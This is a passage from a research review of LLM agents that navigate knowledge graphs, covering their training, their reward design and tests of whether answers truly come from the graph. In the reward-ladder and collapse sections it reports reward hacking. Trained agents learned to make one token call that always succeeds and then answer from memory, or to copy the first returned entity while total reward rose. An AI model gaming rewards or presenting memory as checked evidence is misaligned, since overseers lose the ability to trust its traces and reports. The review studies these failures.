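Ghandi and colleagues report that models often collected the right evidence but gave their answer in the wrong format. They also mention agents getting caught in cycles in the graph or struggling to answer after too many calls, but they don't count how often this happened.

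### Different answers to the same fault

An agent that takes a wrong turn on one attempt may avoid it on the next. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) studies this variation in agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. The graphs link services and other components that depend on one another. The agent starts from an alert and has to find the component that caused the problem.

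The IBM researchers ran ReAct agents three times on each of 35 faults. They compared pass@3, the share of faults diagnosed correctly in at least one run, with majority@3, the share diagnosed correctly in at least two. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of these agents, scored 89 per cent on pass@3 and 74 per cent on majority@3. It was right in all three runs for only 51 per cent of the faults, so it diagnosed more than a third of them correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others.

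These results also show that mistakes are correlated across runs. If every run had the same independent chance of success, a pass@3 of 89 per cent would imply a majority@3 of about 53 per cent, and all three runs would be right only 14 per cent of the time. Evidently, some faults were easy on every run and others were consistently hard. Running an agent several times therefore helps less than it would if the runs were independent, and someone still has to know which answer to trust. In fault diagnosis, testing a wrong answer may mean restarting or changing a working system.

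Many agents that failed never reached the faulty component, even though a chain of links led to it from the alert. The models seldom ignored relevant evidence once it was in the prompt. When Jha and colleagues reordered the investigations to follow the path from the symptoms to the cause, majority@3 improved by 14 to 70 per cent, depending on the model. The new order was itself a hint, because choosing it required knowing the answer, although they say it added no new information.

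Early conclusions could also mislead the agent. In an example from Jha and colleagues, a flash sale sends extra traffic through several services until a database runs out of memory. The database looks like the cause, and an agent that stops there would recommend restarting it. The agent can find that the sale caused the overload only by going back up the chain of services and comparing traffic levels.

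### Remedies that researchers have tested

Ziomek and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for choosing the link closest to the target. Its success rate rose from 22.5 to 67.5 per cent on easy games, but only from 1.3 to 4.6 per cent on medium ones, and it still won no hard games. The training treated each choice separately, so the model got no practice in recovering from a mistake. Adding a summary of the current article to the prompt slightly improved some models' scores on easy games and lowered others.

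Software can prevent loops simply by blocking pages that the agent has already visited. *Textual understanding boost in the WikiRace* (Ebrahimi, Fuhrman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a small text-similarity model that always moved to the page whose title was closest in meaning to the target. The model reached the target in three of ten games without the block and in all ten with it.

Blocking revisits would probably help a chat model less. The similarity model had no memory, so once it returned to a page, it would repeat the same loop forever, whereas a chat model can read its history. The games also allowed 5,000 hops, enough for random clicking to succeed in nine games out of ten. The improved version averaged 155 hops, far more than LLM-WikiRace's limit of 30. A strict block can also stop an agent from returning to a useful hub, although Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed revisits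 when no unvisited page was available. Blocking only the links an agent has already tried from the same page might work better.

Jha and colleagues went further and took control of the search away from the model. In their system, EoG, ordinary code selects which component to examine next and records the model's conclusions. The model examines one component at a time and labels it as the origin of the fault, a symptom, healthy or uncertain. If a label changes, the code has the model re-examine the neighbouring components. In the flash-sale example, this is how the system stops treating the database as the origin of the fault.

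The table gives F1 scores for identifying the component at fault:

| Model | ReAct, pass@3 | ReAct, majority@3 | EoG, pass@3 | EoG, majority@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22.9% | 8.6% | 88.9% | 86.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.6% | 5.7% | 84.1% | 79.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 48.6% | 28.6% | 85.3% | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.6% | 74.3% | 94.5% | 92.1% |

EoG made the weaker agents much more accurate and nearly closed the gap between occasional and consistent success. Most of the improvement remained without the rechecking of neighbours. On majority@3 recall (the share of true causes found), GPT-5.1 scored 11.4 per cent with ReAct, 82.9 per cent with EoG's search alone and 88.6 per cent with rechecking. Rechecking helped weaker models more. But EoG also gave the model prepared evidence about each component, so the order of the search may not explain all of the improvement.

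Jha and colleagues also put the EoG procedure into a ReAct agent's prompt. With Gemini 3 Flash, recall was 71.4 per cent on pass@3 and zero on majority@3. If each fault counts as simply found or missed, the agent found 25 of the 35 faults in exactly one of the three runs and none in more than one. With the same pass@3, independent runs would be expected to find about nine faults at least twice. They think the model had too much to keep track of, but that doesn't explain why it never found the same fault twice. An error in the runs or the scoring seems at least as likely, so this test is weak evidence that the procedure can't work as a prompt.

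## Training agents to navigate, and the shortcuts they learn

A prompt can describe a good search procedure, but a model may not follow it. Training changes the model itself, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the steps of example searches that reached the right answer, so the examples need to be good. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts questions itself and a program scores each attempt with a reward, which the model must not be able to earn by a shortcut.

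### From expert queries to example walks

Few people have written out graph searches step by step, and paying them to do so is expensive. But the questions in WebQSP and CWQ come with SPARQL queries that find their answers. For Graph Explorer, Chen and colleagues turned these queries into example walks as follows:

1. A program converts each query into a sequence of tool calls. It starts from an entity that the query names and turns each triple into a hop. A condition that some fact must exist becomes an intersection of two sets, and "sort and keep the first" becomes a call to the sorting tool and another that keeps the top members.
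2. The software runs the calls on Freebase under the display limits that the trained agent will face. It records the prompt that the agent would have seen before each call.
3. The program compares each call with its prompt. If any call uses an identifier that doesn't appear there, the program discards the whole walk.
4. The model trains on the remaining walks, learning to produce each call from the prompt before it.

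For the *Jaws* query shown earlier, the program would produce a call to find *Jaws*, a hop along "directed by", a hop along "place of birth", a call to read the city's name and a call to finish. If Spielberg had so many relations that the display limit cut "place of birth" from the list, the second hop would still be correct, but the relation's name would be missing from the prompt. A model trained on many such examples would learn to write relation names that aren't in its prompt, which Chen and colleagues wanted to prevent.

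The 74.4 per cent of CWQ questions that passed this check gave 20,643 walks. These walks gave 164,016 pairs, each containing a prompt and the correct next call, or about eight per question.

SPARQL queries contain no reasoning, so these walks have no thoughts to imitate. Chen and colleagues could have had GPT-4 write some, but they worried that the model would learn the style of the explanations instead of using the results in front of it. They put the same fixed text in every thought field and trained the model only on the calls. In the notation introduced earlier, training minimises

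*L*(θ) = −E[log π_θ(*u*ₜ | *x*ₜ₋₁)],

where θ stands for the model's adjustable weights and E is the average over all the pairs. The loss is small when the model, given the prompt *x*, assigns a high probability to the expert's call *u*.

To test the visibility check, Chen and colleagues trained one model on 8,000 walks that passed it and another on 8,000 unfiltered walks. They tested both models on 1,000 CWQ questions with finish-or-fail scoring, which counts only answers submitted within the budget. The model trained on filtered walks scored 71.2 per cent, and the other scored 64.6 per cent.

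Most of the gain came from submitting answers to more questions. The first model answered 82.9 per cent of the questions and the second answered 76.7 per cent. About 86 per cent of the first model's answers were right, compared with about 84 per cent of the second's. Training on all 20,643 filtered walks raised the score by only another 2.4 points, so removing the bad walks helped more than adding 12,643 good ones.

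The check also shifts the training questions towards shorter walks, because long walks have more chances to fail it. Filtering reduced the share of walks with ten or more steps from 12.9 per cent to 6.0 per cent, and the longest walk from 34 steps to 16. The model trained on filtered walks may therefore have benefited partly from simpler examples. Long searches remained difficult for Graph Explorer, which answered 81.5 per cent of questions correctly when the reference route had two hops but only 52.1 per cent when it had five.

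Chen and colleagues also tested whether the trained agent depended on the relation names it could see. They removed the relations needed for the reference route from the displayed lists but left the graph unchanged. The agent could still have used the missing relations by writing their names, but its score fell from 73.7 to 6.0 per cent. This is good evidence that training taught it to choose from the lists instead of recalling relation names.

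### Random paths and teacher models

To train GraphWalker on more kinds of path than the CWQ questions contain, Xu and colleagues used a program that starts at an entity in Freebase and follows random relations for two to five hops. The program uses only relations that appear in CWQ's training queries and avoids those with too few or too many neighbours. In other examples, paths from two starting entities meet at a shared answer.

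Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a question to fit each path. For example, it turned a path from the BYU Cougars to their location and then to Mountain Time Zone into a question about the basketball team's time zone. GPT-4o-mini grades the questions, and the program discards any that score below nine out of ten. GPT-4o-mini also sees the correct next call at each step and writes a thought to explain it. This produces 14,855 walks. Without the grading, the model's CWQ score after imitation training alone was 46.2 per cent instead of 68.3.

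For a second set, GPT-4o-mini searched for the answers to 6,000 CWQ questions itself, sometimes reaching dead ends and going back. Xu and colleagues kept only the searches that gave the right answer and had that answer in their tool results. At the average costs they report, the GPT-4o-mini calls for both sets cost about $215.

Sun, Hao and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on the original Search-on-Graph, gave the expert query to a teacher model instead in *Search-on-Graph-R1*. The teacher, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, treats the query as a set of directions and follows it with the same lookup tool that a smaller student model will use without ever seeing the query. To find the capital of the state whose major export is apple trees, for example, the teacher goes from the apple tree through a mediator node to Washington, then to Olympia.

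The team kept a walk if its answer matched the reference and all its calls ran without error. 96.0 per cent of the CWQ walks passed, compared with 74.4 per cent for Graph Explorer, but this test is more lenient because it doesn't check whether the student could have seen each identifier. The teacher's instructions require it to list an entity's relations before choosing one, which should prevent most uses of identifiers the student couldn't have seen.

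The team also changed the tool to accept several entities at once. With the original tool, the model often looked up only some of the entities on a list and missed the answers it would have found through the others.

### Reinforcing the better attempts

Both teams followed imitation with a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each question, the model makes several attempts, eight in both projects, and a program gives each attempt a reward *r*ᵢ. GRPO then calculates how much better or worse each attempt was than the rest of its group:

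*Â*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / standard deviation(*r*)

GRPO calculates an attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attempts have an advantage of about +1.73, and the others have about −0.58. Training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely and that of the others less likely. Every token that the model wrote in an attempt gets the same advantage, so GRPO works without identifying which call helped.

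The full objective is

*J*(θ) = E[(1/*N*) Σᵢ (1/|τᵢ|) Σⱼ min(ρᵢⱼ*Â*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢⱼ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*Â*ᵢ)] − β*D*_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

*N* is the number of attempts, |τᵢ| is the length of attempt *i*, and ρᵢⱼ is the new model's probability for token *j* divided by the old model's. The clip removes any benefit from changing a token's probability by more than a fraction ε in one update. *D*_KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, normally the one produced by imitation training, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that movement.

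If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that succeeds on 1 per cent of its attempts will fail all eight about 92 per cent of the time. Example walks help by making it more likely that some attempts will succeed.

Xu and colleagues used the simplest possible reward for GraphWalker, 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. For Search-on-Graph-R1, Sun and colleagues multiplied three terms:

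*r* = *g* × *r*_em × *f*(*n*),  *f*(*n*) = max(0.3, 1 − 0.05 × max(0, *n* − *T*))

The first term, *g*, is 1 if the model made at least one call and ended its answer in the required format, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the answer is an exact match and 0 otherwise. The third reduces the reward if the number of calls, *n*, exceeds a threshold *T*, which the team set from the lengths of the teacher's walks. A correct answer that takes two calls more than *T* gets a reward of 0.9, and a wrong answer gets 0 regardless of the number of calls.

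Both teams tested each stage on CWQ:

| Training | GraphWalker, Qwen2.5-7B | Search-on-Graph-R1, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 35.3% |
| Example walks only | 68.3% | 86.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 70.6% | 63.0% |
| Both | 79.6% | 88.7% |

(The *Search-on-Graph-R1* paper gives slightly different figures elsewhere, 32.2 per cent for the untrained model and 86.3 per cent for the one trained only on walks.)

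Reinforcement learning helped Search-on-Graph-R1 most when examples were scarce. With 2,700 training questions, it raised the CWQ score from 79.1 to 86.9 per cent. With 8,700 questions, imitation alone reached 86.3 per cent, and reinforcement learning added only 2.4 points. The procedure also worked on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, which scored 89.4 per cent on CWQ.

The order of the examples seemed to matter for GraphWalker. When Xu and colleagues mixed the two sets of walks instead of starting with the random paths, the final score fell from 79.6 to 70.2 per cent, slightly below the score with no walks. They conclude that the model must learn to explore before it can learn to recover from mistakes. That may be right, but it's surprising that the same examples would be useless in a different order. They report only one score for each version, so the mixed run may simply have gone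 badly.

In one of their examples, the agent has to name the home stadium of the 1946 World Series winners. A model trained only on random paths found Busch Stadium and confirmed that the St. Louis Cardinals played there, but answered "St. Louis Cardinals". Another version, trained only on GPT-4o-mini's searches, stopped after two calls and answered "Sportsman's Park", one of the venues for the 1946 series. The fully trained model looked up the team's stadium and gave the reference answer, Busch Stadium.

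Reinforcement learning made GraphWalker's searches longer and Search-on-Graph-R1's shorter. On correctly answered questions, Search-on-Graph-R1's average number of calls fell from 4.98 to 4.80 on CWQ and from 2.68 to 2.28 on WebQSP. The difference probably comes from the rewards, since only Search-on-Graph-R1's reward penalized extra calls.

### Why the scores are not like for like

Explore-on-Graph, another system from 2026, also trains Llama 3.1 8B on examples and then by reinforcement learning. The paper's subtitle calls the reward "path-refined", presumably because it depends on the reasoning path as well as the answer. According to Sun and colleagues, separate software extracts part of the graph for each question beforehand and puts it in the prompt as text. The model reasons over this text and never makes a lookup, so it does not navigate the graph, despite the system's name.

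| System | Base model | Source of examples | Reward | Access to Freebase | CWQ | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph Explorer | Qwen3-8B | Expert queries converted by a program | None | Lookups with display limits | 74.0% | 80.2% |
| GraphWalker | Qwen2.5-7B | Random paths and GPT-4o-mini's searches | Exact match | Lookups, with a second model ranking the results | 79.6% | 91.5% |
| Search-on-Graph-R1 | Llama 3.1 8B | Teacher guided by expert queries | Exact match, format and number of calls | Lookups | 88.7% | 91.7% |
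| Explore-on-Graph | Llama 3.1 8B | – | Path-refined | Extracted facts in the prompt | 82.6% | 92.8% |

Explore-on-Graph can't get lost, but it also can't recover a fact that the extraction missed. Search-on-Graph-R1 has to find facts as well as interpret them, which makes its lead on CWQ impressive, but the two systems have different inputs, so their results aren't directly comparable.

GraphWalker uses a second model to decide which relations the agent sees, and without the second model its CWQ score falls to 74.8 per cent. GraphWalker was trained only on CWQ, so its WebQSP score measures how well that training transferred. Sun and colleagues trained a separate model for each question set.

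The table gives Graph Explorer's results under finish-or-fail scoring. Under best-effort scoring, it reached 78.4 per cent on CWQ, nearly the same as GraphWalker. The comparisons within each paper are therefore more informative about training methods than the table's ranking.

Sun and colleagues claim that their agent gets its knowledge only from lookups and can't fall back on memory. Their reward doesn't enforce this, because a model could make one irrelevant call, answer from memory and still get the full reward. Search-on-Graph-R1 averages nearly five calls on CWQ, so it probably doesn't do this often. But Sun and Kazakov found that a model can learn to do this.

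### A ladder of rewards

Sun and Kazakov trained Qwen2.5-7B to use the four graph operations described earlier, which return only an empty list when a lookup fails. They used GRPO throughout and tried a series of rewards, designing each new one to fix a problem with the last.

The model first learned the format from 5,000 walks that a program built from the reference paths, with thoughts filled in from three templates. After this stage, it made almost five calls per question, but its answer exactly matched the reference for only about 0.1 per cent of them.

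To see whether the agents used what they retrieved, Sun and Kazakov measured the correct-via-tool rate, the share of all questions for which the answer is an exact match and contains, word for word, at least one entity that a tool returned. This rate can count a remembered answer that a tool also happened to return, and it can miss answers that the tools helped with less directly. Overall, it probably undercounts the answers that depended on tools, since their best agent's score fell by 12 points without tools, about twice its correct-via-tool rate.

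The table shows the results on all 3,531 CWQ test questions:

| Reward | What earns it | Exact match | Correct via tool | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Exact match and word overlap | 0% | – | 0 to 1 |
| Valid steps | The answer, well-formed calls, a relation on the reference path, and thoughts that match the calls | 32.5% | 0.03% | 1.0 |
| Varied tools, step 100 | The answer, different operations, and lookups that return something | 32.2% | 3.03% | 2.3 |
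| Varied tools with a stronger tether, step 400 | The same | 38.4% | 3.77% | 3.0 |
| Quoted entities, step 250 | The answer, different operations, and lookups whose results appear in the answer | 39.5% | 9.57% | 3.0 |
| Varied tools after self-distillation, step 500 | The same as varied tools | 40.0% | 5.81% | 3.0 |

When Sun and Kazakov rewarded only the answer, none of the final model's 3,531 responses followed the required format. They say the reward came too rarely for the model to learn from. This explanation fits a second version of the run, which rewarded only exact matches, better than the first, which also gave partial credit for word overlap.

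Rewarding only the answer can work. GraphWalker and Search-on-Graph-R1 both improved with this reward, even without example walks, but their untrained models could already answer 35 to 41 per cent of CWQ questions. Sun and Kazakov's model started from almost zero, so nearly all of its groups would have contained no exact match to reinforce.

They next added rewards for valid steps. The model learned to make exactly one call per question and then answer from memory. It always chose the operation that lists the relations leading out of an entity, the only one that never returned an empty list. This call names no relation, so it presumably earned nothing for following the reference path, but it reliably earned the reward for well-formed calls. Only one of the 3,531 questions counted as answered correctly through a tool. With 16 attempts per question, the model did no better with tools than without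 them.

The next reward gave half its weight to using different operations, a quarter to lookups that returned something, and a quarter to the answer. After 100 training steps, the model made more calls and used some of their results. Its exact-match score was almost the same as before, so anyone measuring only accuracy would have missed the change in its behaviour.

By step 150, the model had begun writing its tool calls inside the part of the response reserved for thoughts. By step 200, the software could no longer read the calls, and by step 250, the model was repeating itself and getting almost nothing right.

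Sun and Kazakov attribute this drift to a reward that didn't specify the format, and suggest that the model also gets too little corrective feedback after malformed calls. But a call that the software can't read should earn nothing, which ought to discourage the error. GRPO may fail to correct it because, once every attempt in a group contains unreadable calls, there is no better-formatted attempt to reinforce.

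Raising β, the strength of the tether, from 0.05 to 0.25 kept the model closer to the format it had first learned. The model remained stable until at least step 400 and reached 38.4 per cent exact match. Across the five strengths tested, however, results didn't improve steadily as the tether got stronger.

### The collapse

The stable agent answered 38.4 per cent of questions correctly, but only 3.77 per cent counted as correct via a tool. To make it use more of what it retrieved, Sun and Kazakov replaced the reward for non-empty lookups with one for productive calls, meaning calls that returned at least one entity that then appeared in the answer:

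*r*_retrieval = productive calls / all calls

This term carried a quarter of the total weight, the answer another quarter, and using different operations the remaining half. Checking whether a call was productive didn't require the reference answer, so a similar reward could in principle work on questions that nobody has answered.

At first, the new reward worked as intended. Over the next 250 steps, the correct-via-tool rate rose at every 50-step check, from 3.77 to 9.57 per cent. The agent still made three calls per question, so it was getting more use out of the same number of lookups. Exact match rose slightly, from 38.4 to 39.5 per cent.

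At step 300, the correct-via-tool rate and exact match were both zero, and the agent made one call per question instead of three. The looser containment score had fallen from 46.1 to 12.1 per cent, and by step 400 it was 6.3 per cent. Sun and Kazakov changed no training settings between steps 250 and 300. They repeated the experiment with four random seeds, and each time the agent peaked between steps 200 and 250 and reached zero exact match by step 300.

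They hypothesize that the model learned to make one call, copy the first entity it returned and stop. The *Jaws* question shows how the reward could encourage this. Only the last of the four calls in a proper search returns Cincinnati, so the search earns 0.25 on the retrieval term. An agent that goes straight to "directed by", answers "Steven Spielberg" and stops earns 1 on that term, because its only call was productive. It loses the reward for the right answer but avoids a longer search that might fail.

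The measurements fit the start of the collapse well. Between steps 250 and 300, the answer term fell from 0.41 to almost zero, while the average total reward rose to its highest value of the run. Judging by the total alone, the agent would have seemed to be improving. The model's calls also became more alike, which is consistent with it settling on a single routine.

But the retrieval term averaged only about 0.51 at step 300. With one call per question, each attempt scores either 0 or 1 on this term, so about half the attempts were failing to copy an entity. By step 400 the average had fallen to about 0.09, so the model had mostly stopped earning even the reward for copying. The shortcut plausibly explains how the collapse began, but not why the agent kept getting worse.

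The collapse also suggests that it matters how the reward terms are combined. Search-on-Graph-R1 multiplies them, so a wrong answer receives nothing, whereas Sun and Kazakov add them, so a wrong answer can receive up to three-quarters of the total. Multiplying the terms would have removed the reward for copying a wrong entity. Sun and Kazakov didn't test this, and it might have failed for the same reason as the answer-only reward if the model had started with too few correct attempts.

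### Remedies

The plain-language error messages described earlier didn't prevent the collapse. Both runs that combined them with the quoted-entities reward had dropped to one call per question by step 150, with no correct answers on a sample of 200. The messages may have made the problem worse by giving the model more text to copy.

Changing the reward worked better. In three further runs, a model earned the retrieval term only if at least two different calls had returned something. None of these runs collapsed before they ended, at steps 300, 350 and 400. The agents kept making three calls per question and answering some questions correctly using the tools.

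This is the strongest evidence that the one-call shortcut caused the original collapse, because the new condition specifically removed the reward for it. But the runs were short, and a model might eventually learn to make two easy calls before copying an entity.

The best exact-match score came from self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own successful attempts. Sun and Kazakov ran the stable agent from step 400 on the 27,639 entries in their training set. They kept 14,082 attempts with the right answer, the right format and at least one productive call. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on these attempts and used GRPO with the varied-tools reward.

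The resulting agent reached 40.0 per cent exact match, and the average over four runs was 40.2. This stage did not need example walks from the reference paths, since a version without them did about as well.

The gain over the stable agent was less than two points, and the correct-via-tool rate of 5.81 per cent was well below the earlier peak of 9.57. The filter kept 50.9 per cent of the attempts on training questions as usable, but the same agent succeeded on only 3.77 per cent of test questions by essentially the same criteria. Some difference is normal because the agent had practised on the training questions, but one this large suggests that the filter or the measurement didn't work quite as described.

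Sun and Kazakov also tested what limited the self-distilled agent. Supplying the correct relation in every call raised exact match by only 0.20 points, and correcting the entity instead raised it by 0.42. Fixing just one may help little because each lookup needs both to be right, and a multi-hop search needs several correct lookups in a row.

All of these experiments used the same question set, stripped-down interface to Freebase and training algorithm, and the collapse occurred in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, with one reward. Most of the other rewards had only one full run each. Besides changing the reward, one step on the ladder strengthened the tether and another added new training examples. A 14-billion-parameter version reached 40.2 per cent, but its training recipe was different, so the result doesn't show whether a larger model would avoid these problems.

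Sun and Kazakov also applied the self-distillation procedure to Llama 3.1 8B. After imitation training, the model used tools on 44.4 per cent of questions. This fell to 0.1 per cent after 50 steps of GRPO and to zero after 100, while its exact-match score rose from 28.4 to 34.5 per cent.

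## Whether the answer comes from the graph

The traces of the Llama agent that stopped using its tools contained no lookups, so its answers must have come from memory. When an agent does make lookups, as most do, it is much harder to tell whether an answer came from the graph or from what the model already knew.

Whether the answer comes from the graph matters because developers often present these agents' work as checkable. The strongest argument for this is that ordinary software records every call and result, so a person can follow the search from the topic entity to the answer, rerun any doubtful lookup and find the step that went wrong. If the mistake is in the graph, an expert can correct the triple, and every later search that uses it will benefit. Sun and colleagues make this case for Think-on-Graph, describing its reasoning paths as explicit and editable, and they add that updating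 a graph is much cheaper than retraining a model. Search-on-Graph makes a similar argument. By contrast, nobody can look inside a model that answers from memory and find the entry for a fact such as Spielberg's birthplace.

The argument holds only if the answer depended on the recorded results. Suppose the graph of six facts wrongly listed Spielberg's birthplace as Cleveland, and an agent looked it up and answered "Cleveland". Correcting the triple would correct the answer only if the agent had taken the answer from the graph. If the model would have answered "Cleveland" without the graph, it might still do so after the correction. The trace of the original search would look the same in both cases.

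Sun and Kazakov's one-call agent is an extreme example. If asked where the director of *Jaws* was born, an agent like this would request the relations leading out of *Jaws*, receive "directed by" and "release year", and answer "Cincinnati". The trace is accurate and the answer is right, but the tool never returned Spielberg or Cincinnati. The agent's correct-via-tool rate was bound to be close to zero because it requested only lists of relations, which contain no entities that could match the answer. The lists could still have helped the model recall the answer, so Sun and Kazakov needed another test to find out whether they did.

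### Taking the tools away

The most direct way to test whether answers come from the graph is to ask the same questions without the tools. Sun and Kazakov gave their agents 16 attempts at each question and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. They then removed the tools and repeated the test. A model may recall an answer on one attempt and miss it on another, so 16 attempts give a better idea than one of what it could have answered from memory.

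| Agent | Questions | Gain from having tools |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for valid steps (the one-call agent) | 500 | −0.4 points |
| Rewarded for varied tools, step 100 | 500 | +14.2 points |
| Rewarded for varied tools, stronger tether, step 400 | 500 | +11.4 points |
| Self-distilled | 200 | +11.5 points |

The one-call agent solved two fewer questions with its tools than without them, which is no difference at all. The agent at the top of the range solved 71 more. (The self-distilled agent's figure comes from a smaller sample and a setting that made its attempts less varied, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.)

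The tools also did more for the self-distilled agent than make up for unlucky attempts at recall. It solved 38.4 per cent of the questions in one attempt with tools, but only 36.5 per cent in 16 attempts without them.

This test measures how many questions the agent needed the tools for, which may be fewer than the number it used them for. If a model knows that Spielberg was born in Cincinnati but looks it up anyway and copies the result, removing the tools won't change its answer. The gain from tools can therefore understate how often an agent relies on the graph. It can also overstate this reliance, since a model trained to begin with a search may do badly without one simply because the situation is unfamiliar. The one-call agent didn't have this problem, but its habit of searching was weaker.

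Another approach is to look only at questions that the model can't answer from memory. Sun and Kazakov identified 2,556 CWQ questions that the untrained Qwen model failed in all ten attempts. The self-distilled agent answered 26.9 per cent of them correctly, but the one-call agent answered 18.3 per cent even though it gained nothing from its tools. Training on similar questions may have taught the one-call agent some of the facts, or just how to phrase an answer so that it matched the reference. Failure by the untrained model therefore doesn't show that a trained version needed the graph.

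### Matching answers to tool results

Comparing scores with and without tools gives a figure for the whole test set but doesn't identify which answers depended on the graph. The correct-via-tool rate is an attempt to check this for each answer. The self-distilled agent had an exact-match score of 40.0 per cent but a correct-via-tool rate of 5.81 per cent. Of the 1,408 correct answers that Sun and Kazakov sorted by source, only 205 contained an entity that a tool had returned.

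Their software labels the other 1,203 "correct-via-memory", but it can't detect whether the model remembered anything. It applies this label whenever a correct answer follows at least one call and doesn't contain a returned entity. When the agent lost its tools, its score fell by about twice its correct-via-tool rate, so the matching rule probably misses some answers that depended on lookups.

One likely reason is that the same thing can have several names. The worked example in Graph Explorer's prompt asks which country has Westminster as its capital, and the graph returns "Korolevstvo Angliya", which is Russian for "Kingdom of England" in Latin letters. An agent that read this and answered "England" would have used the graph, but word-for-word matching would give it no credit. (An agent that answered "Korolevstvo Angliya" to an English question would almost certainly have copied it from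 the tool, so odd names are useful evidence.)

Lookups can also help without returning the answer. In Think-on-Graph's Australian example, the model gets the prime minister from the graph and supplies his party itself, so the answer depends on a lookup even though its text never appears in the results. The same happens if a lookup rules out one of two candidates and the model names the other.

Small software details may matter even more. In Sun and Kazakov's definitions, the program converts the answer to lower case and removes articles and punctuation before checking whether it contains a returned entity. They don't say whether the program treats the entity's name the same way. If it doesn't, "Steven Spielberg" won't match "steven spielberg". Such a mismatch could help explain why so many attempts on training questions passed the self-distillation filter while so few test answers counted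 as correct via a tool.

Canedo found an error of this kind in his own work. He asked models to cite the triples they had used and had a program check the citations against the supplied facts. When he supplied the facts in the query language Cypher, the models often cited them in that notation, which the program didn't recognise. Only 68.6 per cent of the citations seemed genuine. After he corrected the program, the figure was 83.9 per cent.

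The self-distilled agent probably took more than 5.81 per cent of its answers from the graph, but less than 40 per cent. These tests don't narrow the range much further.

### Hiding the relations an agent needs

When Chen and colleagues left Graph Explorer's agent with its tools but hid the names of the relations it needed, its score on CWQ fell from 73.7 to 6.0 per cent. The score of an agent that made a token lookup and then answered from memory would barely have changed, so the drop rules out that explanation for most of Graph Explorer's correct answers. It is the clearest evidence in any of these experiments that an agent's answers depend on the graph.

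Even so, the model might have been able to answer more than 6 per cent of the questions from memory. Chen and colleagues report only a finish-or-fail score, so an agent that searched in vain and ran out of steps scored zero even if it knew the answer. Training also hadn't prepared the model for a missing relation, because the team had discarded every example in which the next step used a name that wasn't visible. It may therefore have followed a wrong relation instead of answering from memory. A best-effort score on the same test would help to separate these possibilities. Some of the 6 per cent may not have come from memory either, since the graph may have contained another route to the answer.

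Chen and colleagues also checked every call in ordinary runs for names that were not in the agent's prompt. They then recalculated the score without counting correct answers from runs that used such names. The score fell only from 74.0 to 73.1 per cent on CWQ and from 80.2 to 79.8 per cent on WebQSP, so nearly all the correct answers came from runs in which the agent used only names in its prompt.

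This check doesn't require changing the agent's tools or rerunning its searches, but it covers only part of the trace. Chen and colleagues report violations involving relations, entities, attributes and sets, but none involving the text of the final answer, which the agent writes itself when it submits. An agent could follow several visible relations, submit an answer it remembered and still pass. An agent can also fail the check while doing useful work. In four of the nine correct runs that failed, the first violation was a hop along a relation that wasn't visible in the prompt but did exist in the graph.

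### Labelling the source of each answer

In *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) try to make the score account for the source of each answer. Their system first builds a chain of relations from the topic entity to a set of candidate answers. If the question contains a further condition, the system builds another chain to test the candidates against that condition.

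One of their example questions is which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" Nate Robinson played for. The first chain finds eight teams that Robinson played for. The second follows the "fight song" relation from those teams and leaves only Washington Huskies football, the reference answer. Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph made 32 and 30 calls to the model, respectively, then stopped using the graph and answered "University of Washington" from the model's memory, so a long search does not guarantee that the answer comes from the graph.

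When the search for a condition fails, Liu and colleagues' system asks the model to filter the candidates using its own knowledge. If the system can't find any candidates, the model answers from the question alone. Each answer *i* gets a weight *wᵢ* according to how the system produced it:

- 1 if the answer came entirely from queries run on the graph
- 0.5 if the graph supplied candidates and the model chose among them
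- 0 if the model answered from memory

The Knowledge Grounded Rate is the average weight over all *N* questions:

KGR = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *wᵢ*

With GPT-4.1-mini, Liu and colleagues report these results:

| System | CWQ, F1 | CWQ, KGR | WebQSP, F1 | WebQSP, KGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | 41.2% | 30.3% | 57.5% | 56.5% |
| Plan-on-Graph | 42.2% | 37.1% | 64.0% | 63.3% |
| Compositional Chain-of-Relations | 57.8% | 69.1% | 78.0% | 90.4% |

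For their own system, the top label means that every answer is in the graph at the end of a recorded path. The database produces the final list, so the model can't add a name from memory. The model can still use its memory to choose the relations, perhaps based on where they should lead. Other developers could do the same. Graph Explorer's agent, for example, submits its answer as text, but it could instead submit the handle of a set and let the software list the names.

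The comparison with other systems is less convincing. Liu and colleagues say they applied the same criteria to every method, but in Think-on-Graph the model always writes the final answer after reading the paths. On a strict reading of the criteria, none of its answers could earn more than 0.5, so its KGR couldn't exceed 50 per cent. But it scored 56.5 on WebQSP, so some answers must have earned the full weight, and it isn't obvious why.

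The metric also favours the system that Liu and colleagues designed alongside it. When they removed the chain that tests conditions and let the model judge them instead, KGR on CWQ fell from 69.1 to 49.8 per cent. Some of that fall was automatic, because the metric gives the model's judgements only half credit. F1 also fell, from 57.8 to 52.0 per cent, which is better evidence that checking conditions against the graph helped.

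Liu and colleagues also multiply KGR by F1 to get a combined score, Faithful-F1, but this score doesn't show whether the correct answers came from the graph. If a system takes 50 of 100 answers from the graph and the rest from memory, and only the graph answers are right, KGR and F1 are both 0.5 and Faithful-F1 is 0.25. The score is the same if only the remembered answers are right. Weighting each correct answer by whether it came from the graph, before taking the average, would avoid this.

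### Telling a model to use only the supplied facts

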